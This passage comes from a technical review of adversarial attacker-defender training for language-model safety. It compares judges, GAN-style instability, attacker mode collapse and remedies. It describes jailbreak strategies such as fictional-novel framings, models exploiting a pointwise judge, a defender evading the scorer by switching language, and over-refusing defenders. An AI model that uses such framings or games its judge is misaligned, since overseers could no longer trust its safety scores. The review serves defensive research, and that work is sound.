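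| Harmful, but the judge misses it | 1 | 1% | 28.0% |

The defender has become much safer, but 28 percent of its answers are still harmful, and the judge detects almost none of them. A fixed judge keeps rewarding these undetected answers, just as Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator kept rewarding very long ones.

The attacker does not correct this error either, because no player gains by exposing a false negative. When the judge labels a harmful answer safe, the attacker gets no reward for the prompt that produced it and learns to send that prompt less often.

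If the judge gives false positives, the attacker learns to send prompts that draw harmless answers the judge labels harmful, and the defender then learns to avoid those answers. The attack success rate rises and then falls while actual safety stays the same, and the defender may become less helpful.

Errors also distort the measured success rate, and the distortion grows as the defender improves. If the true rate is $p$, the judge misses a share $m$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the measured rate is

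$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

With $m = f = 0.1$, a true attack success rate of 50 percent is measured as 50 percent, but a true rate of 2 percent is measured as 11.6 percent. In the second case, about 84 percent of the attacks that the judge counts as successful actually failed.

### How often judges are wrong

Recent audits have found that judges make large errors on text unlike the text developers usually test them on. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed only the style of the model outputs in a dataset, which raised the false negative rate of some common safety judges by up to 0.24. When they altered the outputs specifically to mislead the judge, some judges classified every harmful output as safe.

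*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. It compared judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from typical adversarial tests and concluded that the judges substantially overestimate how often attacks succeed. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. The paper attributes this partly to adversarial prompts, which can produce distorted, unnatural text unlike the harmful answers that judges have learned to recognise. A new attack may therefore score higher just by causing more false positives.

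The two audits are compatible because they changed different things. Together they suggest that a judge's error rate depends on how the text was produced, which changes during training. The coin-flip result may apply less to attacker-defender training than to attacks that search for strange strings of characters, since KL penalties keep both players close to fluent text. Neither audit measured how a judge's errors change while two models train against it.

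*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a third audit, reports milder results. Two raters labelled 240 answers and settled their disagreements. On the 132 answers that they classed as clearly safe or clearly harmful, GPT-4o agreed with them 103 times and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, 102 times. Each was wrong on about 22 percent of these answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges disagree, so the error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

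The choice of scorer can also change the results for a model that has had no adversarial training. Paulus and colleagues and Bullwinkel and colleagues both tested the starting model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four collections of harmful prompts, including many jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Paulus and colleagues used GPT-4o as the scorer, while Bullwinkel and colleagues used the classifier recommended for each collection.

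| Attack success rate of the untrained defender | Scored by GPT-4o | Scored by the recommended classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 18.8% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 85.9% |
| Do Anything Now | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 23.7% |

Other details of the two tests may also have differed. But the differences go in both directions, so no single correction would make the two sets of figures comparable. This affects Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison of their defenders with AdvGame's, because they copied the AdvGame figures from Paulus and colleagues. Their best defender and AdvGame's both have an attack success rate of 4.7 percent on HarmBench, but different scorers produced the two numbers.

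### Judging answers in pairs

Paulus and colleagues tested whether the way the judge evaluates answers affects how well training works. In their standard set-up, the judge reads two answers side by side and picks the better one. In the alternative, the judge scores each answer separately, and the training program treats the higher-scoring answer as the winner. Both versions use DPO, so they differ only in whether the judge sees the two answers together.

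The pairwise judge also scores answers numerically, and the instructions that Paulus and colleagues publish for harmful requests use a scale from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. A plain refusal should get 3 to 5, and an answer that redirects the user to safe information can get 8 to 10. GPT-4o, which had no part in training the Qwen models, scored the final attacks. ArenaHard, a test of demanding everyday requests, measures helpfulness.

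| Defender (Qwen2.5-7B) | HarmBench ↓ | WildJailbreak ↓ | Do Anything Now ↓ | ArenaHard ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| Trained with pairwise judging | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Trained with pointwise judging | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |

Pointwise judging roughly doubled or tripled the attack success rate and removed most of the gain in helpfulness. Paulus and colleagues report a single figure for each set-up, without a spread over repeated runs. But the 22-point gap on WildJailbreak is about four times the standard deviation of 5.4 points that Bullwinkel and colleagues found between repeated runs of their own full method.

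During training, the pointwise run had looked better, with higher validation rewards for both the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues call this misleading because each run's rewards came from its own judge. They take it as a sign that models can exploit a pointwise judge more easily. That is plausible, since exploitation would raise scores while results on an outside test got worse. But the two judges may also use the scale differently, and a judge that ranks answers less accurately would produce a worse defender even if neither model exploited it.

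The experiment rules out the explanation that pairwise judging helps by cancelling the error of a judge that is too generous to all answers to a certain prompt. That error also cancels when the program compares two separately scored answers, so the benefit must come from better rankings.

Pairwise judging doesn't remove the judge's consistent preferences, and DPO can amplify them greatly. Suppose the judge prefers one phrasing to another in 99 of 100 comparisons for no good reason. DPO treats this as a reward difference of $\log 99$, about 4.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model then raises the odds of the preferred phrasing by a factor of $e^{46}$, or about $10^{20}$. IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the preference rate directly, which cannot exceed 1, so the ideal model raises the odds by a factor of about 134 in the same case. Paulus and colleagues point out this difference between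 bounded and unbounded rewards, but in their tests the IPO version of AdvGame was about as safe as the DPO version, with attack success rates of 4.7 percent on HarmBench and 7.8 percent on WildJailbreak.

The results were more mixed with GRPO. Switching to a pairwise judge made the defender safer but noticeably less useful, so Paulus and colleagues used the pointwise judge for their main GRPO results. They also compared 7- and 32-billion-parameter judges. The smaller one gave higher rewards, which they again regard as a possible sign of exploitation. They don't claim that pairwise judging is always better, and they suggest that a better-designed reward might solve part of the problem.

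### Adding fixed rules to the judge

Bullwinkel and colleagues kept a pointwise judge, GPT-4.1, but made high scores harder to get. The judge scores each text on several criteria, and the program multiplies the scores, so doing very well on one criterion cannot make up for failing another. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have a product of 0.08 but an average of 0.63.

Two simple rules then override the judge. The first sets the attacker's prompt score to zero if the layout of its message, such as code blocks or numbered lists, indicates that the attacker is answering the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe this as a common fault in multi-turn conversations. The second sets the defender's reward to zero if the request is in English and more than 30 percent of the letters in the answer are not Latin, which stops the defender from evading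 the scorer by changing language.

These rules take little compute and work the same way every time, but they cover only the tricks that the engineers had already noticed. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed other parts of the method in their experiments, but not the rules, so they did not test how much the rules contribute. They used a separate classifier to measure attack success at the end. The separate classifier matters most for the training runs in which only the attacker learned, because GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the model under attack and may have had the same blind spots in both roles.

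### DuoGuard, where the defender is a classifier

Another response to a judge's fixed errors is to train the judge as well. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with DuoGuard, a system that detects unsafe text in several languages. Its training game is closer to a GAN than most attacker-defender training is. One player is a safety classifier, and the other is a language model that writes texts the classifier gets wrong.

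The game starts from about two million texts from public datasets, each with a label of safe or unsafe. The generator rewrites a text $x$ with label $y$ into a new text $\tilde x$ in a chosen language, and the instructions tell it to preserve the label. The generator's reward is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability:

$$\min_{p_\theta} \max_{p_\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

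Here $p_\theta$ is the classifier and $p_\phi$ the generator. In each round, the generator writes eight versions of each text. The program adds the misclassified versions to the training data and retrains the classifier from scratch on all the data collected so far. It then uses DPO to train the generator to prefer versions the classifier got wrong over those it got right.

Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that the players converge to it at a steady rate if $\beta$ has a suitable value. Like Goodfellow and colleagues' proof for GANs, the theorem is about whole probability distributions, not network weights. It also assumes that both players give their best reply each time, whereas in the GAN proof only the discriminator does. The generator's best reply multiplies the reference probability of each text by $p_\theta(y \mid \tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$. If the classifier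 labels one text correctly with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.9, the generator favours the first by a factor of 9 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 3.5 billion, so the generator jumps to whatever the classifier currently gets most wrong.

The final classifier has 0.5 billion parameters. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 74.9 across six English test sets. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 averaged 63.4, although it did better on two of the six. Scores in French, German and Spanish rose sharply after the first round. English made up 81 percent of the original data but only 13 percent of the new texts from that round, so some of this gain probably comes from having more data in the other languages rather than from the adversarial training.

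DuoGuard assumes that a rewritten text keeps its label. Suppose 5 percent of the rewrites change the meaning enough that the label no longer fits, and the classifier recognises the true content of any text 90 percent of the time. The program then counts 9.5 percent of all rewrites as misclassified because the classifier is wrong, and 4.5 percent because the label is wrong, so about a third of the texts it adds to the training data have the wrong label. If the classifier improves to 98 percent, that share rises to 72 percent. The generator also gets rewarded for mislabelled rewrites, so it may learn to change the meaning more often. Deng and colleagues use filtering and self-judgement to keep training stable, and the KL penalty limits how far the generator can drift.

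### TriPlay-RL, where the judge trains too

In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) train an attacker, a defender and a judge, which they call the evaluator. The three models take turns, with one learning while the other two stay fixed. The evaluator classifies each answer, and the defender gets a reward of −1 if the answer is unsafe, 0 if it is a plain refusal and 1 if it is both safe and helpful.

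Tan and colleagues argue that a fixed evaluator can't be reliable in the long run, because whether a text is harmful depends on context and involves subjective judgement. Their evaluator therefore learns from the prompts and answers that the other two models produce during training. Its labels come from several safety models, which vote on whether each answer is safe, and from further models, which then assess its usefulness.

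| Evaluator's size | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the two smaller evaluators still gave many wrong rewards at the end. The test used 3,000 answers and was probably easier than the real task, because Tan and colleagues kept only answers on which two automatic labelling methods agreed, which removes many borderline cases.

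They tested the attacker with an outside judge, GPT-5.2. The attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8 to 67.8 percent, so it had learned more than how to satisfy its own evaluator. But none of their experiments compares a trained evaluator with a frozen one while keeping everything else the same. The paper also warns that evaluation errors may grow over repeated rounds and describes the evaluator as "an evolving approximation rather than a definitive authority on safety".

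### Where the labels come from

A GAN can retrain its discriminator indefinitely because the labels are automatic and always correct. Each label records whether a sample came from the dataset or the generator. In adversarial distillation, the label likewise records whether the teacher or the student wrote an answer. Knowing that the defender wrote an answer does not establish whether the answer is harmful, so a judge that trains on new answers needs another source of labels.

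| System | Does the scorer learn during training? | Source of its labels |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | Yes | The known origin of each sample |
| Adversarial distillation | Yes | The known author of each answer |
| AdvGame, AdvGRPO | No | None during the run |
| DuoGuard | Yes | The label of the original text, carried over to the rewrite |
| TriPlay-RL | Yes | Votes of a panel of other models |

The judge cannot supply its own training labels. If it labels a harmful answer safe and is then trained on that label, the training only reinforces the mistake.

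Training produces too many answers for people to label them all. AdvGame uses batches of 32 requests, with two prompts per request and two answers per prompt, so a run of 1,000 steps produces up to 128,000 defender answers. At one minute each, labelling all 128,000 would take more than 2,100 hours.

A panel of models is much faster, but its accuracy depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If seven judges each err 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only about 3 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but 20 percent when they all make the same mistakes. Training moves the players towards answers that most of the panel's members misjudge. The vote also determines what counts as harm. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) trained small safety classifiers on the majority vote of seven judges with different designs and describes the resulting labels as a blend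 of different notions of harmfulness.

Human labels have limits too. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two raters labelled 240 answers, and 108 were still classed as ambiguous or partly harmful after the raters had settled their disagreements. A GAN's discriminator never trains on such cases, because every sample is either real or generated.

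## Instability and loss of variety measured in attacker-defender runs

If attacker-defender training behaves like GAN training, scores in published runs should swing without settling, and the attacker should end up with only a few kinds of attack. Researchers have reported both failures, but neither on its own shows that the cause is the same as in a GAN.

### Whether GRPO training is stable

Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame's two models with DPO, IPO or GRPO. DPO and IPO produced similar, steady reward curves. With GRPO, rewards were lower and fluctuated widely, and results on held-out prompts were erratic and declined. The Qwen defender trained with GRPO gave harmful answers to 14.9 percent of the HarmBench attacks, compared with 4.7 percent after DPO.

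Bullwinkel and colleagues knew of this result but found GRPO stable in AdvGRPO. Their pretrained attacker starts far ahead of the defender, which then catches up. Both models' rewards fluctuate until they settle after about 500 steps.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' evidence for stability is limited. Joint training lasted at most 500 steps, and the rewards settled at about the time it ended. They kept the defender from the point where the attack score levelled off, because they expected that further training would only fit it more closely to the attacker's narrow range of attacks. AdvGame's runs could last twice as long, which left more time for problems to appear. In repeated runs, Bullwinkel and colleagues judged stability mainly by how helpful the defender was on benign requests, and its helpfulness stayed high. That measure could miss circling, because the benign requests come from a fixed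 dataset and not from the attacker.

The defenders from the two GRPO systems also improved by similar amounts. The teams used different scorers, so the table gives the relative reduction in attack success rate from the untrained defender to the trained one. All the attackers and defenders in the table have 7 billion parameters.

| Test | AdvGame with GRPO | AdvGRPO | AdvGame with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
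| HarmBench | 53% | 57% | 85% |
| WildJailbreak | 68% | 63% | 88% |
| Do Anything Now | 13% | 35% | 72% |
| WildGuardTest | 79% | 92% | 97% |

AdvGRPO did better on Do Anything Now and WildGuardTest, but the "unstable" and "stable" runs were about equal on the other two tests. DPO beat both runs on every test. These shares are only roughly comparable, because a scorer's errors can change as the defender improves.

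Several design differences could explain the smoother curves. Unlike AdvGame, AdvGRPO trains the attacker alone first and then updates one model at a time. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes another GRPO system that alternates between the models and prepares the attacker in advance, and credits its design with making training stable. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues' runs remained stable by their own measure when they skipped the pretraining or switched models at every step.

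The treatment of benign requests may matter too. AdvGame's attacker also works on these requests, so as it changes, it pushes the defender towards refusing too much as well as too little. With Llama models, GRPO produced a defender that was safer but much too cautious. Its attack success rate on HarmBench was 1.7 percent, against 7.4 percent after DPO. However, it complied with only 45.6 percent of WildJailbreak's benign requests, compared with 98.8 percent for the original Llama model.

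AdvGame's comparison of GRPO with DPO changed the judge and the sampling as well as the learning method. The GRPO version used a pointwise judge and sampled text from the current models, while the DPO version used a pairwise judge and sampled from averaged models. Switching DPO to the pointwise judge alone brought its defender's rate on HarmBench close to GRPO's, and sampling without averaging raised it to 19.9 percent. Much of the gap may therefore come from the judge and the sampling, not from GRPO itself.

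Even the fluctuations are weak evidence of rotation, because a noisy policy gradient can also make rewards swing. Training a single model with GRPO against a frozen opponent under the same settings could help distinguish the two causes. If the rewards still swung, the opponent's learning could not be the cause. Paulus and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but with DPO.

### Attackers that settle on a few framings

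Bullwinkel and colleagues studied the loss of variety by training three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every harmful request in a test set. The team compared the eight attacks with each other using Self-BLEU, as in the tests of text GANs, and embedding distance, which uses a model that turns each text into a list of numbers to measure how far apart texts are in meaning.

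One attacker trained with ordinary GRPO. The other two used methods meant to preserve the randomness of the attacker's word choices, which researchers measure by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. An entropy of $H$ means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among $e^H$ equally likely tokens. An entropy of 1.02 corresponds to about 2.8 tokens, and 1.60 to about 5.

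The first method was an entropy bonus. It rewarded uncertainty in the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker chooses its framing, whenever the average entropy fell below 2. The second was on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), which estimates whether the next update for each token will raise or lower the entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that their effects on entropy cancel.

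| | Ordinary GRPO | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by about 10 points. It was also hard to tune, since raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacks incoherent. OPEFO kept the entropy steady without lowering the success rate, but the attacks were hardly more varied.

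The samples show why these gains mattered little. The ordinary attacker and the OPEFO attacker almost always claimed to be writing a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, the attacker also mentioned documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work. Bullwinkel and colleagues still count these as one narrow set of strategies, because they all hide the harmful request in a harmless fictional or professional setting.

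Entropy per token is a poor measure of variety in framing. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 1.02, for a total of 102. A free choice among eight equally likely framings contributes $\log 8$, or about 2.1, to that total. If the attacker always used the same framing, its average entropy would fall by only about 2 percent.

The comparison leaves out the attacker before training, so it doesn't measure how much variety GRPO removed. The evidence that variety was lost is the steady fall in entropy during training without a countermeasure and the repetition in the samples.

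The favoured framings also worked well against models other than GPT-4.1. In separate tests, a single-turn attacker of the same size succeeded on 69 to 78 percent of AdvBench requests against three models it had never trained against. An attacker is rewarded for repeating an approach this effective.

### Variety against a defender that learns

Liu and colleagues found that attacks became more varied during training when the defender also learned, as in Self-RedTeam, and less varied when the defender was fixed. They measured variety with Self-BLEU and with the average similarity of the attacks' embeddings from SBERT, a model for comparing the meaning of sentences. By the SBERT measure, the Self-RedTeam attacks were 21.8 percent more diverse than the fixed-defender attacker's.

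That percentage is not comparable with Bullwinkel and colleagues' results. They compare several attacks on the same request, so differences come mainly from wording and framing. Liu and colleagues compare attacks generated during training, which start from many different requests, so their measure also includes variety in subject.

A plot of the attacks based on 1,000 requests placed similar attacks close together. As training went on, attacks from the attacker trained against a fixed defender gathered into a few clusters. For example, it wrote repeatedly about disinformation campaigns, even when the original requests had little in common. By the end, only about half of its rewritten prompts still matched the original request in being harmful or benign, so some of the lost variety came from abandoning the request.

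However, a learning defender did not guarantee variety. In another version of Self-RedTeam, the defender learned but the models did no hidden reasoning before writing, and the attacker was the least varied of all. Liu and colleagues report that hidden reasoning increased the SBERT diversity of attacks by 45.3 percent, about twice the gain they attribute to a learning defender.

Before reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues gave their attacker variety by training it on 8,800 adversarial prompts that used 20 rewriting strategies, such as role-play and persuasion, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro for each rewrite. They report that the attacker later developed new combinations of strategies. This is evidence that the attacker can search beyond its examples, but not that its attacks stayed varied, because an attacker that found one new combination and used it for every request would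 still have collapsed.

### What a learning attacker adds to the defender

Paulus and colleagues tested how much the defender gains from an attacker that keeps improving. In one run, they trained the attacker only to use the required output format, so it never became better at attacking. They trained the defender as usual, with DPO.

| Attack success rate of the Qwen defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
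|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained with the fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained with a learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The fixed attacker alone produced 87 percent of the defender's improvement on WildJailbreak and almost all of it on HarmBench, so most of the gain did not depend on the two models adapting to each other. The learning attacker roughly halved the remaining attack success rate on WildJailbreak and left the defender about as useful as before.

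Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit when they compared self-play with training on a fixed dataset of attacks, with both defenders also trained on ordinary chat examples. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 43.2 percent of the time against the fixed-dataset defender and 24.0 percent against the self-play defender, a reduction of 44 percent. Their headline figure of 65.5 percent matches a less even comparison, in which only the self-play defender had the chat examples. Some of the benefit came from caution, since the self-play defender complied with 80.6 percent of WildJailbreak's benign requests, compared with 89.4 percent for the fixed-dataset defender.

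Training against an attacker with a narrow range of attacks may leave the defender weak against attacks it wasn't trained on. On Do Anything Now, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people wrote and shared online, AdvGRPO's defenders gave harmful answers to 39.3 percent of prompts before training, 25.7 percent after training with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 24.0 percent after training with a 14-billion-parameter one. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range explains this weakness. Compared with the smaller attacker, the larger one lowered the rate on WildJailbreak by more than 10 points but the rate on Do Anything Now by less than 2, which fits their explanation.

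AdvGame's results with Llama make the explanation less certain. After DPO training, the Llama defender's rate was 7.4 percent on HarmBench but 42.0 percent on Do Anything Now, only 7 points below its starting rate. A defender can therefore be weak on these prompts even when trained without GRPO. Training defenders against attackers that differ only in how varied they are would test the explanation directly.

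### Reward maximisation or mode collapse

An attacker can lose variety even if the defender never changes. Suppose it starts with ten equally common framings, one of which succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other nine 60 percent. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the attacker's best strategy uses each framing in proportion to $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the framing's success rate. The best framing's share grows from 10 percent to 45 percent with $\beta = 0.1$, to 86 percent with $\beta = 0.05$, and to 100 percent without a penalty.

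Several experiments fit this account. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers settled on a few framings against a fixed GPT-4.1, and Liu and colleagues' attacker lost variety against a fixed defender. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar case from earlier work, in which an attacker trained against a fixed model asked about stealing in 54.7 percent of its prompts and about killing in 23.1 percent.

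A GAN's generator also narrows when the discriminator is fixed, so these results don't distinguish the two accounts. The accounts differ once the opponent also learns. If attackers jump between modes as GAN generators can, the defender should learn to resist the thriller framing, and the attacker should switch to another and may later return to the thriller.

Detecting when an attacker switches from one narrow kind of attack to another requires measuring variety both at individual points in training and across the whole run. If an attacker used only thriller framings for 100 steps and only documentary framings for the next 100, measuring variety only at the end would miss the switch, and pooling all the attacks would hide that it used a single framing at any one time.

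Liu and colleagues come closest to making both measurements, tracking diversity during training and mapping the attacks at several stages. The co-trained attacker's attacks stayed spread out at each stage, with no sign of moving from one narrow mode to the next. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that attacks narrow during joint training, but their detailed study used only the frozen GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show whether the attacker's favourite framing would change once a defender learned to resist it.

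Even a confirmed switch would not be mode collapse in the strict GAN sense, because no dataset specifies which attacks the attacker should produce, so researchers can compare an attacker's variety only with that of its earlier versions or other attackers.

### Attackers and defenders from different training times

The easiest way to detect cycling is to save both models at several points in training and test every attacker against every defender. The two-framing example shows why the run's own scores are not enough. At first, the attacker uses role-play 80 percent of the time and the defender guards equally against role-play and research. Their strategies then circle the equilibrium. The table gives the attack success rate at four points in the cycle, leaving out the slow outward drift.

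| Point in the cycle | Current attacker against current defender | Original attacker against current defender |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 50% | 32% |
| Halfway | 50% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 50% | 68% |

The current models' score is 50 percent at all four points, so it doesn't show any change. The original attacker's success rate falls while the defender is guarding against role-play and rises again after the defender shifts to other attacks. If the defender kept improving, that rate would fall and stay low.

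AdvGame reports part of a test for cycling. Paulus and colleagues took the attacker from the same training step as the final defender and gave it ten tries at each HarmBench request. It succeeded on 55.6 percent of requests against the original Qwen model and 11.3 percent against the trained defender. The defender had therefore improved against its latest opponent, but a full test for cycling would also need to include earlier attackers.

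Attack methods not used in training provide some further evidence. PAIR and TAP use a language model to revise an attack after each failure. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0 percent against the original model to 7.2 percent against the trained defender, and TAP's fell from 48.8 to 10.0 percent. A defender that had only shifted its defenses to the attacker's latest framing would probably not have improved this much against both.

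The red-team game by Ma and colleagues keeps a population of attackers and defenders and searches for the combination that an opponent can exploit least. Ma and colleagues report that the game has what game theorists call a "spinning top" geometry. In such a game, strategies of middling strength often beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and these cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies. They take this as a reason to train with a population.

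Their finding suggests that attackers and defenders can cycle, but it comes from a different system and does not show that AdvGame or AdvGRPO did. Testing for cycling would require no further training if the teams saved their models during training. With ten saved versions of each model and 200 requests, testing every attacker against every defender would need 20,000 attacks and answers, less than a sixth of the answers that a full AdvGame run can produce.

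## Which GAN remedies carry over to attacker-defender training

Attacker-defender systems already contain counterparts to several GAN remedies, but their designers mostly added them for other reasons, such as keeping the text readable. In a few cases the designers also trained a version without the counterpart, which gives direct evidence of its effect. For the rest, small games such as the one with payoff $xy$ at least indicate whether the mathematics still holds.

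### KL penalties as damping

A gradient penalty stops the Dirac-GAN from circling because it charges the discriminator for being steep. Charging both players of $xy$ for their distance from the origin also works. With a quadratic cost of strength $\beta$, the value becomes

$$f(x,y) = xy + \frac{\beta}{2}x^2 - \frac{\beta}{2}y^2$$

and the players move according to $\dot x = -y - \beta x$ and $\dot y = x - \beta y$. The Jacobian is

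$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -\beta & -1 \\ 1 & -\beta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = -\beta \pm i$$

The players still circle the origin as fast as before, but their distance from it now shrinks as $e^{-\beta t}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, each full turn cuts the distance by 47 percent. Simultaneous steps converge if the step size is below $2\beta/(1+\beta^2)$, which is about 0.2 for this $\beta$.

A KL penalty is approximately quadratic for small changes, so it can serve this purpose in attacker-defender training. In the example with two framings, suppose the reference attacker uses role-play and research equally often. An attacker that uses role-play with probability $\tfrac12 + a$ then has a KL divergence of about $2a^2$ from it. If the defender has the same kind of penalty, the eigenvalues change from $\pm 2i$ to $-4\beta \pm 2i$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and steps of 0.05, the distance from the equilibrium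 falls tenfold about every 153 steps, whereas it slowly grows without the penalty.

Unlike R1, a KL penalty also moves the solution, because it penalizes distance from the reference model wherever the equilibrium is. If the penalty in the $xy$ game is centered on a reference point instead of the origin, the equilibrium moves away from the origin by $\beta/\sqrt{1+\beta^2}$ times the reference point's distance. That fraction is about a tenth for $\beta = 0.1$ and 71 percent for $\beta = 1$. More damping therefore increases the error, and the equilibrium approaches the reference point as $\beta$ grows. Lin, Yang and colleagues reduced a similar error in image GANs by gradually weakening their penalty during training.

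Paulus and colleagues set the KL penalty's weight to $\beta = 0.1$ for both models, while Bullwinkel and colleagues use 0.1 for the attacker and 0.05 for the defender. Neither team's ablations vary the penalty, so they do not measure how much it steadies training. The penalty doesn't guarantee steady training, since AdvGame's GRPO version had the same penalty and its rewards still fluctuated widely. It also may not preserve diversity very well, since Damani and colleagues report that their KL penalty was generally less effective at this than their discriminator.

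### Slope penalties and training in embedding space

R1 requires inputs that can change by tiny amounts, so it has no direct counterpart for prompts made of words. The continuous alternative is to attack the numbers that represent the words inside the defender. Let $e$ be the embeddings of a prompt and $\ell(e)$ the defender's loss, which is high when it is likely to give a harmful answer. The attack looks for the small shift $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and training then lowers the loss at the shifted point. For small $\varepsilon$,

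$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(e+\delta) \approx \ell(e) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_e \ell(e)\|$$

so the defender pays for its slope at the prompts, much as R1 makes a discriminator pay for its slope at real images. Training computes a new shift at every step, so there is no second model with weights of its own for the defender to circle with. La Malfa and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Xhonneux and colleagues that works in embedding space because attacks on discrete words take more computation.

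Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with latent adversarial training, a related method that shifts the defender's hidden activations. Both defenders were 8-billion-parameter Llama models, though from slightly different versions.

| Test | Latent adversarial training | AdvGame with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 7.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 5.8% | 6.4% |
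| Do Anything Now attacks that succeed | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| XSTest benign requests answered | 62.0% | 88.0% |
| ArenaHard score | 20.7 | 41.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard score (reasoning) | 15.4 | 71.8 |

Latent training resisted jailbreaks shared online far better than AdvGame did, but it produced a much less useful model. The two methods differ in nearly every respect, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either result comes from a flatter slope. Embedding attacks can also reach points that no sequence of words produces, and guarding against those points may make a defender less useful.

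### Averaging the models that write the training data

AdvGame keeps a moving average of each model's weights. The averaged attacker writes the prompts and the averaged defender writes the answers, while training updates the current models on the resulting comparisons. The averaged models also become the final attacker and defender. Yazıcı and colleagues averaged a GAN generator's weights only outside the training loop, so averaging could improve the images but not affect training.

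Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95. If each step keeps 95 percent of the old average, the average covers roughly the last 20 steps. Their printed formula swaps the two coefficients, which would make the average almost identical to the current model. The formula as printed is unlikely to be what they used, because averaging had a large effect in their results.

| How the Qwen defender was trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
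|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| DPO, averaged models write the data | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO, current models write the data | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO, averaged models write the data | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |
| GRPO, current models write the data | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

With DPO, removing the averages eliminated more than half of the improvement on HarmBench and two thirds of it on WildJailbreak, the largest effect on safety of any change in the main DPO ablations. With GRPO, averaging was harmful, and the defender ended up worse than the untrained model on HarmBench and Do Anything Now. This is probably because a policy gradient assumes that the model being updated wrote the samples, whereas DPO can learn from pairs of answers from any source.

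The theory of rotation does not explain the gain with DPO. Suppose each player of $xy$ responds to a moving average of its opponent, and let the averages $X$ and $Y$ follow the players at rate $c$:

$$\dot x = -Y, \quad \dot y = X, \quad \dot X = c(x - X), \quad \dot Y = c(y - Y)$$

For every value of $c$, this system has eigenvalues with positive real parts, so the players spiral outward. At $c = 1$ these eigenvalues are about $0.30 \pm 0.62i$, and the quadratic penalty on $x$ and $y$ must be stronger than about 0.47 to make the players converge. Without the averages, any positive penalty would be enough. Unlike an optimistic update, which anticipates the opponent, an average lags behind it.

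AdvGame uses a moving average as a practical substitute for the opponent in Nash-MD, a method by Munos and colleagues in which a model plays against a mixture of itself and the reference model. The mixture reduces how strongly the players react to each other, and in the tabular case the last iterate provably converges. But after 100 steps at a decay rate of 0.95, only 0.6 percent of the moving average still comes from the starting weights, so it is mostly a delayed copy of the current model.

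The benefit probably comes from smoothing instead. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes, which makes training unstable. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of using the averaged models during training from the effect of keeping them at the end.

### Keeping the two models balanced

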